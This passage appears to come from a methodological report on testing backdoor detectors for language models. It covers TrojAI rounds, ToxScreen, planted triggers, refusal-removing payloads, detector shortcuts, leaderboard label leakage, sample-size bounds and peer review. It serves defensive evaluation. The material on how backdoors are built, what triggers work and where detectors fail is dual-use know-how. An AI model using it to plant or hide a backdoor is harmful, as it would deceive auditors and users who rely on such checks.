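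The August 2023 question-answering round admitted models by F1 score, which measures how closely an answer matches the expected one on a scale from 0 to 1. Models needed more than 0.75 on clean questions, and more than 0.75 against the attacker's chosen answer on triggered ones. Reese and colleagues collected models that met the clean standard but not the triggered one. Most had triggered scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The researchers then measured how well each detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 separated these weakly backdoored models from the clean models in the original test set.

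The detectors did almost as well as before, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of under 0.05. Detectors with higher original scores did not lose noticeably more. Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not simply adapted to strong backdoors.

The April 2024 language-model round gave a different result. Reese and colleagues found 12 models that met the MMLU standard but in which every trigger fell short of 95%. These detectors took longer to run, so the researchers tested only each team's best submission as of July 2024. Four of these submissions had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test set. On the 12 models with weaker triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

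The two experiments are hard to compare. The question-answering backdoors were truly weak, whereas the second definition would count a language model with an ASR of 94% on each trigger as weak. The models, the detectors and the original difficulty of the test also changed between rounds, and 12 models are too few to measure the size of the drop. The second experiment does show that four detectors with perfect scores were not equally good. A buyer who chose among them using the original leaderboard could have picked the one that does no better than chance when backdoors are less reliable.

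Outsiders can build a similar test only for the question-answering round, which supplied 390 of the leftover models that NIST published.

Another analysis in the same report shows why a fall in detection should not automatically be blamed on a low ASR. It covered 40 of the 209 language models, whether or not they had passed the admission rule. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a linear probe, which classifies new prompts using the difference between the model's average internal activity on prompts that set off the backdoor and on prompts that don't. The probes worked better on backdoors with a higher ASR (correlation about 0.8).

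Most of that correlation between ASR and the probes' ROC-AUC disappeared once the researchers accounted for where the builders had placed the payload. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the training examples put the payload directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The correlation with ASR was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second. These probes classify prompts and need labelled examples, so the figures do not apply to a scanner of whole models. But a set of weak backdoors may share some other feature of their construction, and that feature, rather than their weakness, may make them hard to find.

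Testers should remove models whose margin is close to zero from the backdoored group, so that failed backdoors don't count as misses. They can keep the rest, including the weak backdoors, sort them into bands by ASR, and report a separate detection rate for each band. NIST built its October 2024 mitigation round around such bands. For the AI company in Case C, which fears subtle hostility to an unknown target, the lower bands may be more realistic.

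### Shortcuts that make a test too easy

A working backdoor can still be unrealistically easy to find. The backdoored models in the April 2024 round completed the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" by themselves, so a detector could feed a model single words and look for an overconfident continuation, without setting off the payload.

The organisers later switched to payloads that change an answer's meaning, but this dealt with only half of the problem because the triggers were still fixed words or phrases that a model could have memorised. Reese and colleagues note that random words make a precise trigger but are more likely to attract attention. Common phrases are less noticeable but can appear in innocent prompts and set off the backdoor by accident.

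Memorisation is a flaw in the test when a developer uses the test to support a claim about backdoors in general, including those triggered by a topic or a style. It need not be a flaw if the claim is limited to fixed phrases, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model on one repeated phrase will leave the same trace, and Microsoft's scanner relies on that trace.

Fine-tuning the test models from a public source model, as TrojAI's organisers did for language models because of the cost, creates another shortcut for detectors. A detector with access to the source model can subtract its weights and examine only the change. If the clean models are unmodified downloads, the change is zero for every clean model and above zero for every backdoored one. A detector that flags any difference would then score perfectly on the test, but it would also flag every harmless fine-tuned model.

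The test models in the April 2024 round don't have this flaw, because NIST fine-tuned the clean ones as well as the backdoored ones. But the round's two public training models have no clean counterparts, so a team that added unmodified downloaded models as clean examples could have trained its classifier to detect fine-tuning rather than backdoors.

The training method can also reveal which models are backdoored. LoRA changes the weights in a simple mathematical pattern that is easy to recognise. Mixing LoRA with full fine-tuning, as NIST did in that round, is harmless as long as each method is as common among the clean models as among the backdoored ones. If five of six backdoored models used LoRA and only one of six clean models did, a detector that recognised only LoRA would classify ten of the 12 correctly.

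Tests of input-level detectors can also contain shortcuts. In the probe analysis, each triggered prompt ended with the trigger. The researchers first compared these prompts with ordinary text, and probes did well even on the model's raw input, before any layer had processed it, probably because they recognised the trigger's last word. When the researchers ended the clean prompts with the same word, the probes did no better than guessing at first and improved over the first few layers. The second test is fairer because only the backdoor separates the two groups.

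### Clean controls in practice

A clean model's history decides what a comparison with it can show.

| Clean model | Training | What still separates it from the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base | No fine-tuning | Effects of fine-tuning, the trigger and the payload |
| Fine-tuned without the poisoned examples | Same harmless examples | The trigger and the payload |
| Fine-tuned with the trigger and normal answers | Same prompts, including the trigger | The link between trigger and payload |

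ToxScreen's controls are fine-tuned without the poisoned examples, so Hughes and colleagues could separate the backdoor's effect on a model's other abilities from the effect of fine-tuning. Average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the controls' average. But accuracy on one of them, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to ten points. It fell in models with refusal-removing backdoors and rose in those trained to be negative.

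The control for a "pls" backdoor in ToxScreen was never trained on harmful requests ending in "pls", so a detector could separate the two models by detecting which one had learned to recognise the word. The collection has a stricter design for another trigger, with "the year is 2027" in the poisoned prompts and "the year is 2026" in the harmless ones. The control has therefore been trained on an almost identical phrase, and only the backdoored model has learned that the last digit matters.

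For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the trigger paired with normal answers. Besides the trigger word that ranked just as high in the control, these controls exposed a second false detection, in a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. After LoRA training, words associated with refusing appeared in the detector's output, suggesting that it had found the backdoor. The control showed that these words were not evidence of one. Both results had looked convincing when the backdoored model was compared only with the base model. TrojAI similarly trained some of its clean models on data that contained the trigger but kept the correct answers.

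This stricter control would probably also remove the memorisation shortcut, since a model trained on "mercury laboratory thermometer" with normal answers would learn to complete the phrase too. It does not suit every test, because a buyer vetting a supplier's model wants to know how often a scanner flags ordinary fine-tunes, and few of these are trained on an unusual phrase repeated hundreds of times. The agency in Case B should measure the false positive rate on ordinary fine-tunes for similar work, and can then use controls trained on the trigger to find out what the scanner is responding to.

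Controls need testing as well. The planted trigger should have about the same ASR on the control as on the base model. If the control responds to the trigger, either its training data contained poisoned examples by mistake or the payload does not depend on the backdoor. The control should also match the backdoored model in general ability. TrojAI's organisers tried to make all their models accurate because detectors kept flagging ordinary errors as trojans. They also tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that false alarms persisted throughout the programme and sometimes varied with how much training against adversarial examples a clean model had received.

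### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a perfectly matched control can contain a natural trojan and cause a false alarm. Reese and colleagues expect natural trojans in language models to come from biases and accidental patterns in the training data, which make certain wording trigger a toxic or misleading answer.

How common natural trojans are in language models is unknown. The part of the TrojAI report that covers them defines the problem and notes that little research exists. Its experiments, however, examine only models with planted backdoors and one clean model, so they produce no count of natural trojans. What they measure is attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word when it processes the next one. If *A(i, j)* is the weight given to word *j* while processing word *i*, the share of attention that word *j* receives is:

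*a(j)* = average of *A(i, j)* over word *j* and all later words *i*

*share(j)* = *a(j)* ÷ sum of *a* over all words

The researchers averaged this share over all the model's layers and attention heads, the units that calculate these weights. They first examined a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from the SaTML contest, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata". The model declined to help with robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when they added the trigger. The trigger received an unusually high share of attention, but part of this peak comes from the method. The model splits the trigger into seven pieces, and the researchers added up the attention to all of them, which favours long words. They also had only one prompt and no clean Llama for comparison.

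Their test of Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was better controlled. Using five prompts for each trigger, they compared a clean model with two backdoored ones, one that became condescending in response to "thick" and another that did so in response to "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model that had it as a trigger than in the other two. This suggests searching for natural trojans by looking for ordinary words that receive too much attention in clean models, but the researchers left that for later work.

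For image models, the same report proposes a more direct test of false alarms. A tester would score each clean model for how easily its accidental associations can mislead it, then check whether the detector flags high-scoring models more often. Builders could create a range of scores by strengthening misleading associations in the training data. The same design should work for text.

ToxScreen provides the best figures on unplanted triggers in language models, in the form of jailbreaks. The gradient-based searches that Hughes and colleagues ran all ended in generic jailbreaks. One of them adjusts a five-token ending to a harmful request until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Any string that defeats the model's refusals will meet that goal, whether or not it is the planted trigger.

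Their look-up test shows that many random strings can also work as triggers. For the refusal-removing backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the median random candidate had an ASR of 53%. The real trigger ranked only 345th in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same payload, and 23rd in the OLMo model trained to mislabel dangerous requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That may be true of a model that should have strong refusals, but the untouched Mistral in BackdoorLLM already complied with about 84% of harmful prompts, so weak refusals alone are poor evidence of tampering.

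To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how a candidate changes the workings of the model. Let *B* be a number that measures how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing a prompt. It depends on both the weights *θ* and the prompt *x*. The method measures how strongly the two interact in producing *B*:

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

*σ₁* = the largest singular value of *M*

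A large *σ₁* means that small changes to the prompt strongly alter how *B* depends on the weights, as happens when the model is actively refusing. A planted trigger leads the model around its refusal mechanism, so *σ₁* should drop. The test statistic for a candidate *c* is the value with the candidate divided by the value without it:

*ρ(c)* = *σ₁*(prompt with *c*) ÷ *σ₁*(prompt without *c*)

Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, Hughes and colleagues kept those with *ρ* of 0.80 or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The result is promising but needs a test on new models. The supporting plot has only one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers, and the 0.80 cut-off differs from the 0.70 in the method description. The statistic also doesn't isolate the exact trigger when the trigger is a concept. In a model with a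 backdoor for Joe Biden's name, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which weren't planted, had values between 0.14 and 0.22, well inside the range for a planted trigger.

A test-bed for trigger recovery should include the attack success rate (ASR) of random strings in both the backdoored models and their controls. The highest rate among the controls shows what a detector can find without a planted backdoor, and a recovered trigger should clearly exceed it.

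### Checks for a downloaded test-bed

A tester can run most of these checks on a sample of the models before starting the main test.

1. Run each backdoored model on the same prompts with and without its trigger. Move models with almost no margin out of the backdoored group, and sort the others into bands by ASR.
2. Run the planted triggers on the clean models. A clean model that responds has a wrong label, a contaminated training set or a payload that needs no backdoor.
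3. Compare general ability between the two groups. The folders in NIST's April 2024 round can include MMLU results and trigger statistics for each model, and repeating a few of these measurements will show whether the files match the models.
4. Find out which kind of control the clean models are. If they are all untouched downloads, fine-tune some on harmless data before reporting a false positive rate.
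5. Tabulate the label against the base model, the training method, the learning rate and the file size. Then train a trivial classifier on these details alone. If it beats guessing by a clear margin, a detector could be using the same clues.
6. Give each model the first word of its trigger and see whether it completes the phrase. If only the backdoored models do, report results for fixed phrases separately from other triggers.
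7. Insert a few hundred random strings into harmful prompts for both groups and record the highest and median ASR. For the trigger-recovery score, exclude any model in which the real trigger does no better than the random strings.

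## Hidden tests, sample sizes and scores

A detector's score can be misleading even when the test models are sound. The developers may have tuned the detector to those models, a good result on a small test may be luck, and a summary figure can leave out the errors that matter most to a user. The TrojAI programme took unusual care to prevent such tuning.

### How TrojAI hid its test models

For most rounds, the organisers split their models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. They published the training set and kept the other two secret. Reese and colleagues describe how a team entered a detector:

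1. The team registered a contact person at its institution and packed the detector, with all its software, into a single container file that followed a template from NIST.
2. It uploaded the file to Google Drive and shared it with NIST, where a program looked for new entries about every ten minutes.
3. A NIST computer copied the container into a virtual machine with its own graphics processor and no network connection. There the detector examined each hidden model and returned a probability that it contained a trojan. In the April 2024 language-model round, it had 30 minutes per model.
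4. NIST's software calculated the scores, posted them on a public leaderboard and sent the logs to the team alone. The team could enter again about 12 hours later.
5. The organisers ran selected detectors on the holdout set to see whether their scores held up.

Teams could first try their containers on a "smoke test" server, which used a few public models and was only for catching bugs. An official entry also had to be able to retrain itself on a new group of similar models, so the detector would still be usable after the round.

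The organisers withheld the test models from the teams because the programme wanted automatic tools, and researchers with access to the models might have examined them by hand, for example by reading their output.

NIST deliberately published fewer training models over time. The August 2020 image round had 1,104, while some later rounds had one clean model and one backdoored one. This rewarded detectors that needed little tuning but excluded some methods. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a classifier that works directly on model weights, and evaluates it mainly on rounds with at least 40 training models for each architecture. All the language-model rounds have far fewer.

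### What repeated entries give away

Each score an organiser returns reveals something about the hidden models. A team could cheat on the 12 test models of the April 2024 round by submitting a detector that answers 0.9 for one model, identified by some arbitrary property of its weights, and 0.5 for the other 11. The ROC-AUC will be 0.58 if that model is backdoored and 0.42 if it is clean. Repeating this for each model, at two entries a day, would reveal every label in six days.

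Honest teams can exploit the same leak without meaning to. A detector that only guesses has a 4.7% chance of scoring 0.8 or better on six clean and six backdoored models. If a team enters 20 unrelated variants that all guess, there is a 61% chance that at least one reaches 0.8. Real variants resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but the best of many entries will still look better than it is. A 12-hour wait between entries only slows this down, since a team can still make 20 entries in ten days.

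A holdout set guards against detectors adapting to the test set, provided the organisers use it rarely. A detector that has adapted should do worse on holdout models, which have never influenced any choice. But Reese and colleagues list no holdout models for any of the three language-model rounds. The only evidence from hidden models in those rounds is the public leaderboard, so a reader should ask how many entries a team made before its best one.

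### How much the detectors overfitted

Reese and colleagues checked for overfitting in the February 2021 image round, which had 1,007 training, 288 test and 288 holdout models. The score was cross-entropy, where lower is better. Answering 0.5 for every model gives 0.69, and a team "beat" the round by scoring below about 0.35.

The second, third and fourth entries from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it beat the round. Another team's last entry also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Judging Perspecta-PurdueRutgers only on the public training models would have favored its earlier, worse detectors.

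The researchers found no sign that teams had adapted to the test set, since test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores. This is reassuring for a round with 288 test models, but it is weak evidence about a round with 12, where each model has 24 times as much influence on the average score.

They also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. The ARM-UCSD team's entries for December 2020 did well on that round and poorly on the rounds before and after it. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers entries for February 2021 did well on that round and on August 2020, and reasonably on December 2020, so some teams learned to build more general detectors. All three rounds involved image classifiers, and the comparison was possible only because a detector built for one round could run on models from the others.

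In the language-model rounds, a perfect score in one round was a poor guide to the next. After four perfect scores in April 2024, the entries for October 2024, which had 136 test models, scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than that of a program that always answers 0.5. The payloads, base models and detectors had all changed as well, so the drop can't be attributed to overfitting alone.

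### Detectors and training settings

A hidden test set can still be narrow if its builder trained every model in the same way. To check for this, Reese and colleagues recorded which models each good detector classified correctly, then trained a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to predict those successes from the models' training settings. The detector was most sensitive to the settings that mattered most to the tree's predictions.

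Across the rounds analysed, the model's architecture and source data often made little difference to detection. The number of passes through the training data, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update) and the learning rate mattered much more. In an August 2024 round on Windows malware, detectors classified 61% of models correctly when the learning rate was below 0.001 and 50% when it was higher. In a March 2024 round on network traffic, detectors caught 94% of backdoored models trained on at least 15,000 poisoned examples and 62% of those trained on fewer. The 62% figure is very uncertain because it comes from 21 verdicts by three detectors on seven models.

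The analysis leaves out both language-model detection rounds. Reese and colleagues judged that the April 2024 round had too few models (12, with 16 varying settings) and that the October 2024 detectors were too inaccurate to analyse. Yan and colleagues' experiment with small classifiers therefore remains the best evidence on text models.

### The price of secrecy

Only the organiser can check the test models for failed triggers, shortcuts or wrong labels like those in TrojAI's first round, as long as the models are secret.

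Teams also have to do a lot of software engineering. Researchers often write code expecting to be there to fix problems as it runs, but a sealed entry must work unattended on someone else's computer. A team whose container failed to start had to rebuild it, upload it, wait for NIST's program to find it and wait again for the error logs. Organisers, meanwhile, have to run strangers' code without putting their own machines at risk.

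The limit of 30 minutes per model may also stop a slow but thorough search from finishing, so such a method's absence from the leaderboard would not show that it doesn't work.

Test models also don't stay secret. NIST published the April 2024 set in August 2025, so a detector developed after that can't get a blind score on it, even with the official test software.

### What six clean models can show

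NIST states that half of the models in the April 2024 test set are poisoned, and *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports six clean and six backdoored models.

Suppose that a detector with an alarm level fixed in advance flags none of the six clean models. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of this happening is:

(1 − *f*)⁶

At a rate of 10%, the chance is 53%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. It falls to 5% when *f* reaches 39%. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest false positive rate that a run of six correct verdicts leaves reasonably possible. With *n* clean models and no false alarms, the bound is:

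*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to missed backdoors. A detector that catches all six backdoored models could still miss up to 39% of similar ones. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. It caught 36 of 41 fixed-reply models, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 74% to 95%.

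The October 2024 test set is much more informative. If half of its 136 models are clean, as in the programme as a whole, a detector with no false alarms on those 68 would have an upper bound of 4.3% on its false-alarm rate. One false alarm would raise the bound to 6.8%.

A perfect ROC-AUC is weaker evidence than a perfect set of verdicts. It shows that some threshold separates clean models from backdoored ones, but the tester can find that threshold only by looking at the answers. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) reports a perfect ROC-AUC on the April 2024 round. Its scanner looks for the payload instead of the trigger, adding each token in the model's vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. A detector that guessed would rank the 12 models perfectly only once in 924 attempts on average, so the result is very unlikely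 to be chance. But it gives almost no information about how often BAIT would flag clean models in use.

Shen and colleagues also tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted rivals. This test was larger than the hidden one, which reduces the role of luck, but unlike the hidden test it does not rule out tuning to the answers. It also concentrates on payloads that are the same text every time, which is what BAIT looks for.

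Small samples are an even bigger problem for the researcher in Case A, who has to compare detectors. Six clean and six backdoored models form 36 clean-backdoored pairs, so reversing the ranking within one pair changes the ROC-AUC by 0.028. By a standard approximation, a score of 0.80 on that test has a margin of error of about ±0.26. With 68 models of each kind, the margin is about ±0.07. Running both detectors on the same models helps, because hard models then affect both scores and the researcher can compare the detectors model by model. Even so, a lead of 0.03 on 12 models amounts to about one reversed pair and is not evidence that either detector is better.

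### When backdoors are rare

In most test-beds, about half of the models are backdoored, a larger share than anyone expects among the models people download. This share, called the base rate, strongly affects how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored.

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 4.3% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4.3% of the 99,900 clean models, or about 4,296. Only 90 of the 4,386 alarms are right, which is about 2%. In general:

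*share of alarms that are right* = *s* · *b* ÷ ( *s* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*) )

Here *s* is the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false positive rate. With the same scanner, the result changes as follows:

| Backdoored models | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The base rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since no one has measured the real rate. The agency in Case B should work out the result for several base rates. If it has no special reason for suspicion, an alarm justifies investigating the supplier's model but not rejecting it. An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%.

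The scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct at this base rate. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. No language-model test-bed described so far has close to that many independent clean models.

Running a second scanner takes fewer resources. If it had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently of it, 30% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. In practice, both scanners may flag a model because of the same legitimate but unusual fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that different methods make partly different mistakes. They also report that combined detectors did better on the test data but were not always as reliable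 on the holdout models.

### Eight hundred models from six

These calculations assume that each model is a separate draw from the population of interest, but test-beds often break that assumption. Sun and colleagues, for example, reported no false alarms in 430 checks on clean models, but those checks covered only 30 models. Treating the checks as independent would give an upper bound of 0.7% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each model once gives 9.5%, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to accept a model.

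The TrojAI sensitivity analysis has a similar problem. In the Windows malware round, five detectors, four of them from one team, each examined 462 models. The margins of error are calculated as if the 2,310 verdicts were independent. If the detectors had always agreed, the evidence would amount to 462 verdicts and the margins would be more than twice as wide. The 11-point gap between learning rates would probably still be statistically significant with those wider margins, but the smaller gap between batch sizes, 58% against 53%, would not.

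ToxScreen has roughly 800 backdoored models, but Hughes and colleagues made them all from six public ones. Models that share a base share most of their weights, their tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) and their habits of refusal. A detector that fails on one Qwen variant is likely to fail on the next. Statisticians estimate the effect of such clustering as follows:

*effective number* = *N* ÷ ( 1 + (*m* − 1) · *r* )

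*N* is the number of models and *m* is the number per base, here about 133. The correlation *r* measures how much more alike a detector's results are for two models with the same base than for two with different bases. If *r* is 0, the 800 models count as 800 independent models. If *r* is 0.1, they count as about 56, and if it is 1, as six.

Nobody has published *r* for ToxScreen, but it appears to be well above zero. For instance, random strings removed refusals about half the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which makes every refusal backdoor built on that model harder to detect.

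The clean controls probably overlap even more, since two configurations that differ only in where the trigger appears would have controls trained on nearly identical text. Clearing hundreds of these controls shows that a scanner does not flag a few kinds of harmless fine-tuning on six models, but it might still flag an ordinary fine-tune of a seventh.

A tester can set the alarm level on five of the six base models and measure errors on the sixth, then repeat this until each base has been left out once. The spread of the six results shows roughly what errors to expect on an unfamiliar base model. TrojAI's April 2024 round doesn't allow this because all 12 test models come from Llama 2, and its 39% bound applies only to models that NIST fine-tuned from that base.

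### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and *p* is the detector's probability that the model is backdoored, the penalty for one model is:

*penalty* = −[ *y* · ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*) ]

Under cross-entropy, a detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored receives a penalty of 2.3. At 0.999, the penalty is 6.9, although both answers wrongly classify the model as backdoored. Cross-entropy thus rewards calibration, meaning that about 70% of the models given a probability of 70% should be backdoored.

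Teams soon learned to improve their cross-entropy without detecting more trojans. In one round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In the next, a team got the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, by limiting its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. Another entry in that round had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but a better ROC-AUC, 0.992 against 0.958. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme made ROC-AUC its main metric because it measures how well a detector separates trojaned from clean models, whatever scale its scores use.

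The change had a drawback, since cross-entropy measures calibration as well as accuracy, which is why *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* calls it the stricter metric. Calibration matters in Case B because an agency with one model to judge needs to know what a score of 0.8 means, and it can't learn that from a ranking of other models. But calibration on a test-bed doesn't automatically carry over to settings where backdoors are rarer. If half the test models are backdoored, a perfectly calibrated score of 90% corresponds to a probability of less than 1% where one model in 1,000 is backdoored.

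ROC-AUC also doesn't show where in the ranking the errors occur. For example, two detectors tested on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models could both have a ROC-AUC of 0.90. The first ranks 80 backdoored models above every clean one and scatters the other 20 at random among the clean models. The second gives its ten highest scores to clean models, followed by all the backdoored ones and then the rest of the clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the first catches at least 80 backdoored models and the second catches none. BEAT's best result on an unfamiliar attack showed the same pattern.

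A detector can rank models fairly well and still use the wrong alarm threshold, which its ROC-AUC does not reveal. The five detectors in the Windows malware round had an average ROC-AUC of 0.72. Judging from their accuracy figures, they flagged 83% of the backdoored models but also 72% of the clean ones.

A more useful figure for a buyer is the share of backdoored models caught at a false positive rate fixed in advance, such as 5%. The April 2024 round had only six clean models, so its lowest possible false positive rate above zero is one in six, or 17%, and it can't show performance at 5%. Ideally, the developer also sets the detection threshold on separate models, and the tester reports the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold alongside the ROC-AUC.

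### Finding a trigger that is on the list

ToxScreen's look-up test illustrates most of the scoring problems specific to trigger recovery. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 candidates by ASR, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Random ranking would put it first about once in 24,000 tries, so the method detects real backdoors.

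However, the test gives the searcher a lot of help. The trigger is on the list of candidates, and the searcher inserts each candidate where the attacker trained the trigger to appear, at the start or end of the prompt. An auditor would have to guess the position and probably wouldn't have the trigger on their list. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than one time in five. A list of single tokens could never include a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

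Testing each of the 24,000 candidates with about 150 prompts takes some 3.6 million answers. Finishing within TrojAI's 30 minutes would require 2,000 answers a second. Testing every pair of candidates would take about 86 billion answers.

The gradient-based searches in the same paper used no list, which is closer to an auditor's situation, and they never recovered a planted trigger. The look-up result is best read as an estimate of how often a trigger stands out once somebody has thought of it.

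Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This is nearly circular. They explain some failures by noting that random strings worked better than the trigger, so "effective" has to mean that the trigger beats random strings, which is what the ranking measures. The 14 cases in which the trigger ranked first also include the Qwen safety classifier, in which nearly any string worked.

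Luck affects the ranking too. If every random string in a model had a true ASR of 53% (the median for refusals in the 8-billion-parameter Llama), the best of 24,000 strings tested on 150 prompts each would probably score close to 70% by chance. The planted trigger's 97% is well above that, but a score of 68% would not be evidence of a backdoor. Searchers can guard against lucky scores by retesting the leading candidates on new prompts.

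For the backdoor that attacks Elon Musk, Hughes and colleagues measured the headline ASR with one of Anthropic's Claude models. They used a small Llama model for the look-up because judging 24,000 candidates with Claude would have cost too much, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

The SaTML contest instead scored recovery by how harmful a model's answers became when the submitted string was present. In one set of results in the *Competition Report*, where lower is better, the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", scored −5.184, as did the entrant who found that exact string. Two teams did better, at −7.089 and −6.019, with long strings of mostly meaningless text. Under ToxScreen's rules, the entrant with the exact trigger would have won and those two teams would have failed.

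The company in Case C suspects tampering but doesn't know the target. A fair version of the look-up would therefore start with a list of candidate names and topics written by someone who had not seen the triggers, and any trigger missing from the list would count as a miss.

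## What peer review, government testing and company publication vouch for

Few testers will repeat every check on a test-bed before using it. Most rely partly on peer review, government testing or publication by a large company. Each of these involves different checks, so a tester needs to know which ones were done.

### What NeurIPS requires from authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has run a separate track for data sets and benchmarks since 2021. NeurIPS (2025) introduced stricter rules in the track's call for papers. Authors had to host new data sets on a specialist site such as Hugging Face, or on their own site if the data required it, and reviewers had to be able to download everything without asking the researchers. Code had to run and come with documentation. Each data set also needed a Croissant file, which describes its contents in a form software can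 read. The organisers could reject a paper that broke these rules without review. In the post announcing the changes, NeurIPS (2025) explained that reviewers judge data sets inconsistently without clear guidelines and automated checks.

The conference renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors to state which claims their work supports, on what assumptions and with what limits. Reviewers no longer see authors' names by default, whereas in 2025 authors could choose to show them. Authors must also add "responsible AI" fields to the Croissant file. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a minimal set covering limitations, possible biases and intended use.

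These rules help people reuse a backdoor benchmark, and the intended-use field is an obvious place to warn that a collection contains poisoned material. But the rules cover data sets and code, and neither call mentions model weights, which a weight scanner needs, so authors could comply by sharing only poisoned text and a training script. According to NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*, a benchmark that consisted only of an evaluation environment had to meet the code rules in 2025 but not the data rules.

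Large collections of models also fit the system badly. The NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines list limits of 200 to 300 gigabytes per data set on three of the four preferred sites, although authors can ask for more. TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round takes up 305 gigabytes and the October 2024 detection round 318. Researchers who submit data sets above four gigabytes must give reviewers a small sample to inspect. The average model in the April round is nearly 13 gigabytes, so a sample of a few gigabytes would not include even one complete model.

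### What reviewers check

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to consider whether another team could rerun a benchmark from the paper, but does not ask them to rerun it. If the main contribution is software, they should check that the link works, the code runs and the documentation is good enough. They do not have to read the supplementary material, where benchmark papers often put their training settings. The *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* for the main conference (NeurIPS, 2025) similarly allowed a reviewer to be "fairly confident" in a score without having carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

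Reviewers would not have time to do much more. The 2025 track had 1,995 submissions and 2,680 reviewers. If every paper had four reviews, each reviewer would have handled about three papers. The main conference allowed five weeks for reviewing, and BackdoorLLM alone reports more than 200 experiments. The attack success rates in an accepted paper are therefore the authors' own measurements, and acceptance does not mean that anyone else has planted the same backdoors.

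After announcing decisions for the 2025 track, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers and received 851 replies from authors and 155 from reviewers. Of the reviewers who replied, 77% found the data sets easy to access and about 10% had trouble, mostly because of broken links or very large files. Another 11% had not looked at the data and judged it from the paper. Only about 6% of the track's reviewers replied, and they were probably among the more conscientious, so the true share who did not look at the data may be higher.

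The audit also found gaps in the metadata that authors first submitted. Licence information was missing in 11.9% of cases and a description in 4.9%, and few authors filled in the responsible AI fields, which were still optional. These figures measure how well authors documented and shared their data. They are weak evidence of whether a benchmark measures what its authors claim, because checking that would require experts to examine its tasks and labels. In the same survey, 58% of authors thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, while 25% thought review quality still needed to improve.

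NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers along with the authors' replies, so a tester can check whether reviewers asked about clean controls or failed triggers. That is more informative than knowing only that a paper was accepted.

### BackdoorLLM, ELBA-Bench and ToxScreen

BackdoorLLM has the strongest credentials of the three. It appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track, and Li and colleagues report that it also won first prize in a benchmark competition run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The prize is a second favourable opinion of the project but not evidence that anyone retrained the models.

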